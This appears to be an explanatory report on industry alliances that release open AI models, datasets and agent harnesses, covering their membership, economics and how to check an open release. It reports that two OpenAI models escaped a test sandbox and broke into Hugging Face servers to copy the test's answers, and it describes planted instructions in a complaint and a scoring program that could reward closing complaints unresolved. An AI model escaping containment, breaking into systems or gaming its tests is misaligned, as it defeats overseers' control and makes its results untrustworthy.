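# Industry alliances that release open AI models, data and agent harnesses: what the shared infrastructure is for

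## What these alliances are and what they release

Since 2023, technology companies have formed alliances to release and maintain artificial intelligence (AI) models, datasets and software under a common name. The members are separate organisations, often competitors, and include chip makers, cloud providers, banks, universities, security firms and AI developers. Several alliances formed within a few months of each other in 2026. The largest formed that year, the Open Secure AI Alliance, began in July under the chip maker NVIDIA and moved in September to the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open source software projects.

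The precedent for these alliances is open source software, which is code that anyone may read, change and reuse. Between 76 and 99 per cent of commercial codebases contain open source code, according to estimates in the Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026). An AI system is harder to share than an ordinary program because code is only one of its parts, and a company can give away some parts while keeping others.

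### The parts of an agent

Suppose an online shop uses an AI agent to triage complaints. An agent is a language model together with software that lets it take actions over many steps. This one sorts the complaints, settles the simple ones and passes the rest to staff. One customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked and wants the £40 back.

The model takes in text and produces text. Its behaviour comes from its weights, the numbers (often many billions) that make up a trained model. Given the complaint, the model can summarise it or draft a reply. By itself, it cannot open the order database or pay out money.

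The harness is the software around the model that makes those actions possible. It first builds the model's context: the complaint, the shop's returns policy, and a list of tools the model may call, such as ones for looking up orders and issuing refunds. The model first outputs a request to look up the order. The harness runs the look-up, adds the result to the context and calls the model again, which then outputs a request to refund £40. The harness saves the state of the case throughout, so that work can resume after a server restarts, and closes the case once a category, a decision and a reply are on file. NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency* compares the model to a brain and the harness to the body that acts through tools. The comparison understates the harness's role, because the harness also determines what text reaches the model.

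A guardrail is a check that restricts what a model or agent may take in, say or do. The shop might require an employee to approve every refund above £25, including the one for the kettle. Another guardrail might scan incoming complaints for planted instructions, such as a line telling the model to send £500 to a different account.

The runtime is the environment in which the agent's actions execute. The shop's runtime could allow connections to the order database and the payment service while blocking the payroll files and the rest of the internet. A cleverly worded complaint might get past a guardrail that scans text and trick the model, but the model still couldn't reach the payroll files unless the runtime itself had a flaw. NVIDIA's OpenShell is one such runtime.

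On its website, *AI security has to be built in the open*, the Open Secure AI Alliance divides an agent system into seven layers. It uses "harness" only for the layer that orchestrates work and requests actions, and puts memory and tool selection in a separate layer. More commonly, the term includes memory and tool selection too.

Any of these parts can be open or closed, but people argue about the model. The shop can use a closed model only through the developer's product or programming interface, so every complaint leaves the shop's systems, and the developer can change, restrict or retire the model. If the weights are open, anyone may download them and run the model on their own machines, so the shop could keep its customers' messages in house. It could also use its past complaints for post-training, the training that follows the first large run and shapes a model's behaviour and skills.

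The same freedom lets others train a model to stop refusing to help with crime. The Linux Foundation, which favours open weights, concedes that developers lose control of the weights once they release them and that modified versions can be hard to trace.

A developer can open a closed model by releasing its weights, with little else changed. In October 2026 the French developer Mistral offered Mistral Large 4, a model with a trillion weights (also called parameters), as a public preview, and it released the weights later that month. Developers can still set conditions on the use of a model after it is downloaded. Meta advertised its Llama 2 model as open source, but firms with more than 700 million monthly users needed Meta's permission to use it, according to ITPro's *Meta and IBM launch new AI alliance, but where's Google and Microsoft?*

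Open weights also don't show how a model was trained or on what data. Suppose the shop's model rates complaints in broken English as less urgent than others. With the weights, the shop can measure the pattern and try to train it out, but it needs the training data to find out whether the pattern came from there. A fully open release includes the training data, code and recipe along with the weights, which is enough for an outsider to study or repeat the training. The AI Alliance, led by IBM and Meta, describes its Semikong model for the semiconductor industry as fully open. NVIDIA says its open model families ship with weights, datasets and training techniques. These descriptions can cover anything from a sample of the data to all of it, so a user has to check each release.

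### Five alliances and three activities

The table gives the main alliances in order of founding.

| Alliance | Began | Founders | What it publishes | Host |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Alliance | December 2023 | IBM and Meta, with more than 50 founding members and collaborators | Datasets, specialised models, agent software, evaluation tools and guides | The alliance itself, through members' working groups |
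| Agentic AI Foundation | 9 December 2025 | Anthropic, Block and OpenAI | A protocol, an agent framework and a format for instructions to coding agents | Linux Foundation |
| Nemotron Coalition | 16 March 2026 | NVIDIA and eight AI companies | Open models built with members' data and expertise; the first is due in early 2027 | NVIDIA |
| Akrites | 25 June 2026 | Linux Foundation and about 20 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and OpenAI | Repairs to widely used open source software | Linux Foundation |
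| Open Secure AI Alliance | 27 July 2026 | NVIDIA and 36 partners | Security tools for agents, some models, draft guidelines | NVIDIA; Linux Foundation from 2 September 2026 |

When the AI Alliance began, it looked like one side of a divided industry. Its founders included chip makers such as AMD and Intel and universities such as Harvard and the University of Tokyo, but Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI did not join. All but Amazon had joined the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and ITPro suggested that this might explain their absence.

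Two years later, Anthropic and OpenAI, which both sell access to closed models, founded the Agentic AI Foundation with the payments company Block. Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services joined at the top membership tier. The companies shared software used alongside models, and none had to publish model weights to take part.

The word "alliance" covers activities that have little in common, so what a group has contributed depends on which of them it carries out.

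Training a model jointly is the most demanding kind of collaboration, and the Nemotron Coalition is the only one of the five alliances that formed to do it. Under the plan that NVIDIA (2026) announced in March, Mistral and NVIDIA would develop a base model, meaning a model fresh from its first large training run, on NVIDIA's cloud service. The other members would supply data, evaluations and expertise, mostly for post-training. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, promised evaluation datasets and a list of what its users need from a model. LangChain, whose software developers use to build agents, promised a harness. Black Forest Labs would contribute its experience with images and video, and Sarvam its work on language AI for India. The arrangement is lopsided because two companies do the heavy training, and NVIDIA wrote that members "may contribute". The base model was to underpin a family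 of models called Nemotron 4. On 1 December 2026 NVIDIA announced that the first of these, Nemotron 4 Super, would arrive in early 2027, built with the coalition's data and expertise, and that new cybersecurity partners had joined. More than eight months after the coalition's launch, outsiders could not yet download a Nemotron 4 model and judge what the joint work had added to the models NVIDIA was already releasing alone.

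Far more often, members pool tools they have already made. The Agentic AI Foundation (2025) started with three projects, all of which were in use before it existed. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol in November 2024 as a standard way to connect models to tools and data; in the shop's case, it could link the agent to the order database. Block released goose, a framework for building and running agents, in early 2025. OpenAI released AGENTS.md, a convention for the text file that tells a coding agent how to work on a particular project, in August 2025. By the time the companies donated these projects, more than 10,000 servers offered tools or data through the protocol, and more than 60,000 projects and agent frameworks used AGENTS.md. The foundation was not responsible for that early success, but moving such projects into a shared foundation can still matter a great deal, because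 companies are warier of building on a standard that a rival controls.

Members also campaign together. The AI Alliance lists advocacy for open regulatory environments among its work, alongside evaluation and benchmarking. In late July 2026, dozens of companies signed an open letter in favour of open-weight models. Such a letter may influence legislators and regulators, but it produces no artefact.

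Members of Akrites commit engineers and money to repairing open source software that other people wrote, because AI models can now find flaws faster than volunteer maintainers can fix them. In the launch announcement from the Linux Foundation (2026), the head of the security firm Endor Labs said that under 5 per cent of recently found and validated flaws had been patched. Akrites releases no models or datasets and fits none of these descriptions well, but it belongs in this section because the AI developers are members and because NVIDIA named it, a month after the launch, as one of the efforts its own alliance would build on.

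### The Open Secure AI Alliance

NVIDIA announced the Open Secure AI Alliance on 27 July 2026. On 21 July, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped a sandbox, a runtime meant to confine them, during an internal test and had broken into servers at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to copy the test's answers. The open letter followed on 24 July. Journalists differ on what prompted the alliance. SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) ties it to OpenAI's disclosure, while The Stack's *Nvidia moves open security alliance to Linux Foundation* points to the recent release of Kimi K3, a powerful open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) adds another factor, a debate inside the US administration about how to respond to Chinese open-weight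 models. These accounts are compatible, and an alliance with three dozen partners probably took more than six days to prepare.

NVIDIA bases its case for the alliance on the break-in. According to its announcement, *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*, closed AI tools blocked Hugging Face's attempt to analyse the attack because they could not distinguish defenders from attackers. Hugging Face then ran an open-weight model, GLM 5.2, on its own machines to work through more than 17,000 recorded actions. NVIDIA says the alliance's purpose is therefore to give defenders everywhere "open, frontier tools they can trust and control". The announcement describes a need for both open and closed models. It also treats an agent's security as a matter of the whole system, including identity checks, permissions, harness, guardrails and logs, so whether the weights are open is one of several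 factors.

The announcement, which is the alliance's founding text, is partly a lobbying document. In it, the alliance asks policymakers to regard open models, harnesses and security tools as "defensive assets, not liabilities", warns against blanket restrictions on the most capable open models, and calls on governments and companies to fund shared datasets, attack simulators and evaluation frameworks. Many of its members would benefit from the policy it argues for, which is relevant when weighing its technical statements.

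Most of what members brought to the launch was existing work. NVIDIA offered models, weights and data, along with NOOA, a new research framework for agent harnesses. HPE pointed to its contributions to SPIFFE/SPIRE, a system for verifying the identity of software services. Hugging Face cited Safetensors, a file format for weights that cannot carry hidden executable code, but it had offered Safetensors to a different body, the PyTorch Foundation. SpaceXAI had published the code of its Grok Build coding agent and said it planned to release the weights of its Grok models, but gave no date.

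A second batch came on 4 August, during the Black Hat security conference in Las Vegas. Amazon contributed Cedar, a language for writing rules about what an agent may do, and Microsoft listed PyRIT, a toolkit for automated attacks on one's own AI systems. Mistral released the weights of a new safety classifier, a small model that flags harmful content. On the same day, the alliance proposed SAFE, a scheme its members had drafted together for reporting incidents that involve AI agents.

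Sources differ on how many partners the alliance had on its first day. The Linux Foundation's list of 27 July has 37 names, including NVIDIA and the foundation itself. SiliconANGLE put the founding group at roughly two dozen and Converge Digest at more than 40. StorageReview's *NVIDIA's Open Secure AI Alliance Launches With 35+ Members* gives more than 35, but its list includes Mistral, GitHub, Uber and Zscaler, which are missing from the Linux Foundation's. By 4 August, NVIDIA reported more than 120 members.

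NVIDIA kept adding names to its launch page after the launch. By 25 October 2026 the page listed 122 organisations as "inaugural partners", about three times as many as were in the founding group. They included Amazon and Visa, which NVIDIA had presented as new members on 4 August. The list may also be incomplete, because SiliconANGLE named the investment firm BlackRock as a member in August and BlackRock is not among the 122.

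Being listed as a member is weak evidence that an organisation has contributed anything. The alliance's website invites organisations to contribute tools, models or research, to collaborate on standards, or to help shape guidance for policymakers, which are very different commitments. NVIDIA's two announcements describe contributions from 23 members, some of which are research findings rather than code. The August list was only a selection, so the real number was higher. But for most of the 120 members, there was little information in that first week beyond the fact that they had joined.

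Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were not launch partners, and none of them is on the list of 25 October. Their absence drew as much comment as the membership did. The Stack reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said his company stayed out because it was concerned about open-weight models being weaponised, and that he called for mandatory safety testing of all AI models. That concern is less likely to explain why OpenAI and Google are absent, since both signed the July letter supporting open weights, which Anthropic did not sign.

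The three companies do join other shared projects. All three were founding members of Akrites a month earlier, alongside NVIDIA, and all three belong to the Agentic AI Foundation. Neither group asks its members to endorse the release of powerful models. Meta's absence from the Open Secure AI Alliance's launch-day and October lists is odder, because Meta co-founded the AI Alliance and signed the July letter.

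## Deciding whether to contribute and what a company gains

Training a large model is expensive, and a company that releases the weights lets its rivals use them for free. A generation ago, economists were similarly puzzled about why anyone would give away open source software. In *Some Simple Economics of Open Source*, Lerner and Tirole (2002) studied four projects, including the Linux operating system and the Apache web server, and concluded that ordinary self-interest could explain much of the behavior they saw.

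Programmers often started by fixing a problem that held up their own work. Outsiders could also see who had written which part of an open project, so good work brought a reputation among peers, job offers and sometimes venture capital. Companies, by contrast, can't charge for improvements to free software, but they may benefit by selling a complement, a product that becomes more valuable when the software gets cheaper or better. Lerner and Tirole give the example of Intel, which sells processors for personal computers. Those computers also need an operating system. Windows costs money and Linux does not, so Intel's profits would rise if Linux took over the market.

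Lerner and Tirole argue that releasing code a company already owns makes sense if the release raises its profit on a complementary product by more than it would have earned from selling the code. The temptation is strongest for a company that is too small to compete or has fallen behind the leader, because it would have earned little from selling the code. A company with a strong platform may go further and create a free substitute for another company's product. The substitute forces down prices in the neighbouring market, which raises demand for the platform, as Lerner and Tirole note in a footnote that draws on work by the economists Joseph Farrell and Michael Katz. A chip maker could do this by releasing free models that compete with the closed ones other companies sell.

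### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. An AI service charges $0.80 for a task, such as checking a contract. Of that, $0.30 pays for compute (the use of chips) and $0.50 goes to the model maker. Customers buy 100 tasks, so $30 pays for compute and $50 goes to the model maker.

A chip seller then releases a free model that does the task equally well. The price falls by half to $0.40, which covers the same $0.30 for compute plus $0.10 for the model's host. Customers now buy 180 tasks, so compute revenue rises from $30 to $54. Total customer spending falls from $80 to $72 and the model maker loses its $50, but the chip seller earns more because its revenue depends on the number of tasks.

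The chip seller can't spend the whole extra $24 on the model, because the extra chips cost money to make. Suppose it receives all the compute revenue and keeps 75 per cent after manufacturing costs, which is close to NVIDIA's gross margin. It can then spend at most its extra gross profit of $18 on the model without losing money. In a market of 100 billion tasks a year, that limit would be $18 billion a year.

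Each extra task brings in 22.5 cents of gross profit (75 per cent of $0.30). A model that costs $9 therefore needs 40 extra tasks to pay for itself:

| Tasks after the price cut | Compute revenue | Extra gross profit | Gain or loss after paying $9 for the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $30 | $0 | −$9 |
| 120 | $36 | $4.50 | −$4.50 |
| 140 | $42 | $9 | $0 |
| 180 | $54 | $18 | +$9 |

If halving the price raises use by less than 40 per cent, the company loses money by contributing the model. For any other model, the break-even number of extra tasks is the model's cost divided by the gross profit per task.

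Real chip makers face several complications. One is that a free model may run on a rival's chips. If competitors win 80 of the 180 tasks, the chip seller is back at 100 tasks and has also paid for the model. NVIDIA wrote in its report for the quarter to April 2026 that open-source AI on competitors' platforms "could reduce demand for our products and services". Jensen Huang, then NVIDIA's chief executive, sounded less worried on NVIDIA's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) in August, when he said that nearly all open models run on NVIDIA's chips.

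Extra demand is also worth less to a company that can't supply it. Customers' forecasts pointed to a doubling in the year to January 2028, but on the same call NVIDIA forecast growth of about 70 per cent because it expected supply to fall short for that whole period. It raised the forecast to 75 per cent in November (Wheatley, 2026, *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations*). While the shortage lasts, free models can't add many chip sales. They may support higher prices, or build demand for later years, when chips that OpenAI and Anthropic are designing for themselves could take some of NVIDIA's business.

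The chip maker's own model may add little, because customers can already download Kimi, GLM, Qwen and other open-weight models that run on NVIDIA's chips. If those models had already brought the price down to $0.40, another of the same quality would add no tasks. It could still be useful as insurance in case governments restrict Chinese models or their developers stop releasing them. The Decoder's *Nvidia steps into the open-source AI gap* interprets NVIDIA's spending partly as a response to the strength of Chinese open models and a way to keep developers on its hardware.

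Finally, the model maker that loses $50 in the example buys chips. By August 2026, NVIDIA had invested nearly $50 billion in the leading AI labs, and it expected about a quarter of its business the next year to come from labs whose purchases it was helping to finance. Timothy Arcuri, an analyst at the bank UBS, asked Huang whether the rise of open models was good or bad for NVIDIA. Huang replied that the world needs both open and closed models, that use of both was growing very fast, and that only a lack of compute was holding the labs back. This answer is convincing as long as demand exceeds supply. If demand weakened, cheap open models would hurt NVIDIA's investments and some of its largest customers. As Keegan pointed out in *$26B*, NVIDIA could also end up competing directly with those customers.

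### What NVIDIA spends

The best available figure for NVIDIA's planned spending on open-weight models is $26 billion over five years. The Decoder reports that the figure comes from a filing with the US securities regulator and that executives confirmed the plans to WIRED.

That is an average of $5.2 billion a year. NVIDIA's revenue was $115.8 billion in the quarter to October 2026, so at that rate the models would cost it about 1 per cent of sales. They would take up a much larger share of its research spending, about a fifth at the pace of early 2026. With a gross margin of 75 per cent, NVIDIA would need about $6.9 billion of extra sales a year to cover the cost, or 1.5 per cent of its revenue. Extra sales of that size are plausible, but they would be very hard to detect in the accounts of a company whose revenue doubled in a year.

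NVIDIA had $29 billion in cloud agreements at the end of July 2026, according to GfxSpeak's *Nvidia reports Q2’26–FY’27 earnings*. Colette Kress, the finance chief, said in a statement quoted in Jon Peddie Research's *Nvidia financial results for Q226 FY27* that these agreements and the company's data centre leases support all its research, from chip design to self-driving software to open models, so the $29 billion is not a budget for open models. It may also overlap with the $26 billion, since NVIDIA could train the models on rented machines, and adding the two could count some spending twice.

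In September, Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, announced that NVIDIA had also agreed to buy the model-sharing site for $12.93 billion. That is about 86 times the site's revenue, according to *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn* (Stanciuc, 2026). Revenue alone would hardly justify the price, but the site's value as a complement to NVIDIA's chips might. More than 18 million people use Hugging Face, and every model they download has to run on somebody's chips. Huang promised that the site would stay open to all hardware and would not require NVIDIA's.

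In its annual filing, NVIDIA wrote that it had sped up its open model releases "in support of market development". Kari Briski, a vice president, gave a broader reason in a statement in BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia building 1-trillion-parameter Nemotron 4 to rival open AI models* (2026), saying that every company and country needs open models at the frontier for safety, security and innovation. Both reasons may be sincere, but the filing is the better guide to how long the releases will continue, because it ties them to the market for NVIDIA's products.

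### Free riders and large sponsors

Anyone can use an open release, including companies that contributed nothing to it. A company deciding whether to contribute therefore compares the cost with its own share of the benefit. If the total benefit is B, the company's share is s and its cost is c, it contributes when s × B > c.

One large sponsor often pays for a shared project because the project is worth more to it than the whole cost. Suppose (the numbers are again invented) that a tool for testing agents costs $10 million to build and would be worth $30 million to a large chip maker and $1 million to each of 30 smaller firms. No small firm will build it alone. The chip maker will, because it gains $20 million even if the other 30 firms use the tool free.

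If the tool costs $40 million, it is still worth building for the group, but the chip maker would lose $10 million by paying for it alone. The firms therefore need an agreement to share the cost. If each small firm pays $0.5 million and the chip maker pays $25 million, everyone gains. The agreement has to be binding, because each small firm would still do better by letting the others pay. Lerner and Tirole expected this incentive to keep company support for open source limited unless the beneficiaries organised a consortium.

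An alliance can solve this problem if its members commit money or staff, as the members of Akrites do. The Open Secure AI Alliance invites contributions of very different sizes, which makes free-riding easy. Adding members may not help. Lerner and Tirole cite a model by Justin Johnson in which having more potential developers does not necessarily make a project more likely to happen, because each has more reason to wait for someone else to do the work.

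The relevant cost is the extra cost of contributing. The online shop with the cracked kettle, for example, has already paid for its guardrail against planted instructions, so that cost is the same whether or not it publishes the code. Tidying the code and answering users' questions might cost another £30,000. If those users find and fix flaws that would have cost the shop £50,000, publishing is worthwhile unless attackers use what they learn from the code to cause the shop more than £20,000 in losses. This helps explain why members mostly bring work they have already paid for to an alliance's launch.

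Lerner, Pathak and Tirole, in *The Dynamics of Open-Source Contributors*, studied who contributed to 98 open source projects between 2001 and 2004, using email addresses to separate company employees from hobbyists. Companies supplied 44 per cent of contributors in the largest quarter of projects and 21 per cent in the smallest. In projects that had not reached their fourth version, the figure was under 6 per cent. Companies may have joined projects that were already doing well, or their help may have made the projects large. In either case, a new project could not count on much help from companies other than its founder.

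A project's sponsor can also put contributors off. In 1998 Netscape opened part of the code of its web browser under the name Mozilla, and in the first year outside developers made only about two dozen postings. Lerner and Tirole mainly blame the code, whose parts were so entangled that outsiders could not work on one at a time. Netscape had also proposed a licence that would have let it turn contributions back into a proprietary product, and it had to drop that term. Before contributing to a project, a company should check whether the sponsor has kept a similar right.

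Sponsors also change their minds. Meta co-founded the AI Alliance and promoted its Llama models as open, yet by August 2026 NVIDIA was listing Meta among the makers of leading closed models. Huang, who co-wrote the July letter on open weights, resigned in November 2026. Wheatley reported that Kress, now interim chief executive, told analysts it was "business as usual", and NVIDIA's Nemotron plans were still in place on 1 December. If a sponsor loses interest, anyone who has downloaded its model can keep running it, subject to the licence, but would not get the next version or fixes. A company that builds on one sponsor's models therefore needs a plan for replacing them.

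### What the other members gain

A cloud provider rents out chips, so it gains from free models much as a chip maker does. In the worked example, it could collect the hosting charge and part of the payment for compute, whoever made the model. In August, Amazon agreed to offer NVIDIA's Nemotron models on its cloud in a deal that also covered 2 million more NVIDIA processors. But cloud providers also resell closed models, and open models take some of that business, so they have a clearer interest in giving away tools that make agents easier to run on a cloud, such as the permissions language that Amazon contributed.

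Companies that build applications on other firms' models want bargaining power. In *NVIDIA's Open Secure AI Alliance Bets Open Models Beat Closed Ones*, Patience, Montenegro and Ashley (2026) argue that a capable open-weight model gives these companies leverage over the closed labs' prices and product plans. All three are analysts at Futurum, which discloses that it works for many technology companies. Suppose a software firm buys 100 million tasks a year at $0.80 each. If it can credibly threaten to switch to a model that costs $0.40 a task, it might negotiate a price of $0.60 and save $20 million a year without switching. This shared interest can help rivals work together. Lerner and Tirole tentatively suggest that cooperation is easier when the members face the same dominant firm.

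The firm gets this saving whether or not it helped make the open model, so companies of this type have good reason to welcome the model but little reason to contribute to it. They have more reason to contribute when doing so makes the model better suited to their own work. That may be why Cursor promised the Nemotron Coalition evaluation datasets for coding. If the model's developers test it on the tasks Cursor's users do, Cursor benefits more than most companies, though its competitors can download the same model.

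Security vendors can use open models as components of their products. On the August call, Huang described new companies that run defensive agents continuously and in large numbers, and said they could not do so without open models. Membership also has marketing value. In a Futurum survey of 929 security decision-makers, 29.3 per cent put integration with existing tools among their top three reasons for choosing a vendor. Being listed alongside Microsoft and Cisco suggests that a vendor's product will work with those tools, although Patience and colleagues warn that a long list of members is poor evidence that open models are safer. A vendor would be unwise to give away the detection methods its customers pay for, so it is more likely to contribute connectors and shared formats.

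Small model labs struggle to match the leaders' sales, and a free release can win them users. Lerner and Tirole expect companies in this position to have the strongest incentive to release openly. But the model is also a small lab's main product, so a lab that gives it away has to sell something around it, such as hosting, customisation or support. Joining a sponsor's project can also bring computing power that the lab could not afford, as it does for Mistral, which gets to train on NVIDIA's cloud.

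At an NVIDIA conference in March 2026, the labs gave other reasons for contributing. Briski's *The Future of AI Is Open and Proprietary* quotes Mira Murati of Thinking Machines Lab as saying that the large labs could not do all the necessary study of AI by themselves. Hanna Hajishirzi of the research institute Ai2 said that academics and nonprofits also want to be part of the progress, which nearly describes the purpose of Ai2, itself a nonprofit. The companies on stage can make such remarks without committing to anything, so what they later release will be better evidence.

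Even without chips or models to sell, a foundation gains income and influence from a successful alliance, because it depends on membership fees and on companies trusting it with their projects. This gives it a reason to speak well of open models, as the Linux Foundation does.

Members of every type can hope to influence standards. Patience and colleagues compare NVIDIA's release of its harness framework, NOOA, with CUDA, the software for programming NVIDIA's chips. Many developers learned CUDA and then found it hard to leave. If other companies adopt NVIDIA's way of testing and tracing agents, NVIDIA will have shaped those standards without selling a security product. The analysts treat this as a possibility and suggest watching for adoption beyond NVIDIA and the companies close to it. Lerner and Tirole describe a harsher version, in which a participant builds a valuable module for an open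 project, makes the connections to it proprietary and so captures part of what everyone else built.

Releases may also help with hiring. Researchers like to get public credit for their work, and a company can judge outside contributors by their code before offering them a job. Lerner and Tirole report that companies such as IBM hired many Apache contributors. They also cite studies finding that drug companies that encouraged basic research became more attractive to top scientists and were more productive. But competitors can also see who is good. Apple stopped crediting key programmers in its products partly because it feared that rivals would poach them. AI companies compete fiercely for researchers, so the same is probably true for them, but this evidence comes from other industries and is more than 20 years old.

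### Lobbying under a shared name

Companies also benefit from a favourable law whether or not they helped to win it, so lobbying has the same free-rider problem as software. But signing a letter takes so little effort that even a small stake is enough reason to do it. The company with the most to gain can draft the letter, and the others can sign it.

The AI Alliance's campaign over New York's RAISE Act is an example. The act requires developers of the most powerful AI models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. In a post dated 18 November 2025, the alliance urged lawmakers to rethink it. (Four unrelated posts have the same date, so this one may be older.) Few of the alliance's members train models large enough for the act to cover, but many more build on such models and would lose if legal duties made developers less willing to release weights. Open-weight developers have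 particular reason to worry about safety duties because they can't monitor or withdraw a model once people have downloaded it. The governor signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing changes with the legislature, but the timing alone doesn't show that the alliance had any part in them.

NVIDIA's stake is easier to see. Patience and colleagues note that it sells more chips when more models of any kind run on its hardware. *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* (Shepard, 2026) reported that the two companies led the July 2026 call for open-weight models. NVIDIA launched the Open Secure AI Alliance three days later. To Patience and colleagues, the two moves resembled a coordinated push, timed for the debate in Washington about Chinese models. They add that NVIDIA's interest in selling chips doesn't make its security argument wrong. Because of that interest, though,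 the argument needs support from people who don't sell chips.

### Why closed labs join some alliances and avoid others

Anthropic and OpenAI gave software to the Agentic AI Foundation and joined Akrites, but they stayed out of the Open Secure AI Alliance. Complement economics could explain these choices. A closed lab sells the use of its model, and a free protocol that connects models to tools makes that model more useful. Repairs to common open source software protect systems that the lab and its customers run. A strong open-weight model, however, competes with the lab's product and could take the $50 in the worked example. This explanation is inferred from the labs' choices, and they may have had other reasons.

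Only Anthropic has a documented reason of its own for staying out, which is its chief executive's concern about people weaponising open-weight models. Both this concern and the commercial reason favour staying out, so Anthropic's absence can't show which mattered more.

The other explanations are analysts' guesses. Patience and colleagues suggest that Anthropic and OpenAI may disagree with the case for open security tools, may not want to lend credibility to a group built around a rival's platform, or may not have been invited. They add that both labs have argued in public that a developer can't recall released weights once misuse becomes apparent. The labs' position is on record, but its link to their absence is the analysts' inference. That explanation also fits OpenAI poorly, since the company signed the July letter (though Patience and colleagues counted it as missing) and had released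 open-weight models in 2025.

The labs' ties to NVIDIA also complicate the idea that they are avoiding a rival's platform. NVIDIA is a shareholder in several leading labs and their main supplier of chips, and OpenAI's existing and planned commitments to it come to about 12 gigawatts of computing equipment. Google, which also stayed out, designs chips that compete with NVIDIA's and might not want to strengthen NVIDIA's position. But Amazon designs its own chips too, and it joined within eight days of the launch.

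## Checking what an open model and data release contains

Sponsors decide for their own reasons which parts of a model to release, so two releases labeled "open" may have little in common. Anyone planning to build on a release or contribute to one should therefore check each part. The online shop's model is a useful test case because it rated complaints in broken English as less urgent than others, and the shop wants to find out why.

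### Eight things to check

The shop should first check that anyone can download the weights. Developers sometimes announce open weights before they publish any, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) has a separate label for such models. Many models also come in several versions, some compressed to run on cheaper chips, and the shop should test the version it will use. A shop that has the weights can measure the habit, retrain the model and examine the network's internal activity as it processes a complaint, whereas with a closed model it can only send in test complaints.

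To find out when the model picked up the habit, the shop needs the base model as well as the finished weights, and ideally intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. If the base model already has the habit, the habit probably came from the first large training run. If not, post-training probably introduced it. A series of checkpoints can show roughly when during training it appeared.

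The pre-training data, the text used in that first run, may show where the habit came from. The shop could search it for complaints in broken English and see whether they often appear next to words like "spam". Researchers also need this data to check whether it contains test questions, which can inflate a model's score. Suppose a test has 500 questions and 100 of them are in the training data. The model gets 90 per cent of those right but only 60 per cent of the rest, so it scores 66 per cent overall. A researcher needs the data to identify the 100 leaked questions, drop them and report 60 per cent instead.

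Training cutoff dates are a partial substitute for checking the data itself. NVIDIA's *LLM Info*, a fact sheet from August 2026, gives 25 June 2025 as the cutoff for Nemotron 3 Nano's pre-training data and 28 November 2025 for its post-training data. The model's training data can't include a question first written in December 2025, but its post-training data could include one from September 2025.

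Post-training data includes sample conversations, ratings of answers and practice tasks. For an agent, a practice task often comes with a training environment, a simulated workplace in which the model acts and a program scores the result. The scoring program is as important as the task, because if it gives full marks for closing a complaint quickly, the model may learn to close complaints without settling them. A researcher who has only the weights can observe that behaviour but can't tell whether the training rewarded it.

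The training code records how the developer filtered and mixed the data and which settings it used. It could show, for example, that a filter for "low-quality" writing removed many complaints in broken English that appear in the published text. With the code and the data, a researcher can also repeat the training with one thing changed, which is the best way to confirm a cause, though few groups could afford to do this for a large model.

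Evaluation code contains the prompts, harness and scoring rules used to produce the developer's published results. NVIDIA reports that its largest model, Nemotron 3 Ultra, solved between 65 and 70.4 per cent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, depending on which of five harnesses ran the same weights. If two developers publish scores five points apart without their evaluation code, the gap could come entirely from the harness.

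Licences need checking for every part and every version, because the terms can differ within a release and change between releases. Moonshot released Kimi K2 under the permissive MIT licence but added a paragraph. According to the programmer Simon Willison (2026), this paragraph requires attribution from companies whose products exceed 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue. The analyst firm RedMonk (2026) reports that Moonshot chose stricter terms for Kimi K3. Alibaba partly loosened its terms with Qwen 3.8-Max, putting a version with 27 billion parameters under the standard Apache licence but keeping commercial restrictions on the version with 2.4 trillion.

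The last item is a record of data sources, which lists where each dataset came from, who collected it and on what terms. Without it, users can't tell whether a company had the right to share the text it published. The record is useful even when the data isn't released, because it helps users judge which languages or groups the training text left out. In a guide for the European Open Source AI Index, which rates models on 14 dimensions of openness, Dingemanse (2024) compares two models whose makers both called them open source. The BigScience Workshop documented BloomZ's base training data in great detail. Meta described Llama 3.1's as "a new mix of data from publicly available sources", which gives researchers almost nothing to check.

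### What counts as open source AI

The Open Source Initiative, the nonprofit that maintains the standard definition of open source software, has also published a definition of open source AI. It requires that anyone be free to use the system for any purpose, study how it works, modify it and share it. To make those freedoms practical, the developer must publish the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and "data information" detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

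A release can include data information without including all the training data. The Open Source Initiative explains in its *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* that developers must share any training data they can legally pass on. They must say where to get data that is publicly available or for sale. For data they can't share, such as patients' records, a detailed description is enough.

That last rule was the most contested part of the drafting. Some people argued that only full access to the training data makes a system reproducible, transparent and secure. The Open Source Initiative answered that requiring the data would limit open source AI to a tiny niche of models trained only on open data and largely exclude fields such as medicine. This is convincing for people who want to modify a system, since a hospital could follow a description of the data to assemble a similar dataset from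 its own records. It is less so for safety researchers looking for leaked test questions, because they have to search the text itself, which a release can leave out and still meet the definition.

In August 2026, Mozilla compared sixteen notable open releases and found that none supplied the data recipe that the definition requires. Developers seem more willing to adopt a familiar licence than to publish this recipe. According to the Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*, half of the ten most-used models in Mozilla's figures have a licence approved by the Initiative, though such a licence doesn't supply the missing data or code.

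Some releases are more complete. Mozilla's technology chief, Raffi Krikorian, opens the same report with the example of a Swiss public consortium that released its model's weights, data and training code. When volunteers tested the definition for the Open Source Initiative, five models passed: Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and T5. Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral did not. The organisation doesn't certify models, so users have to judge for themselves whether a model meets the definition.

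### Two releases compared

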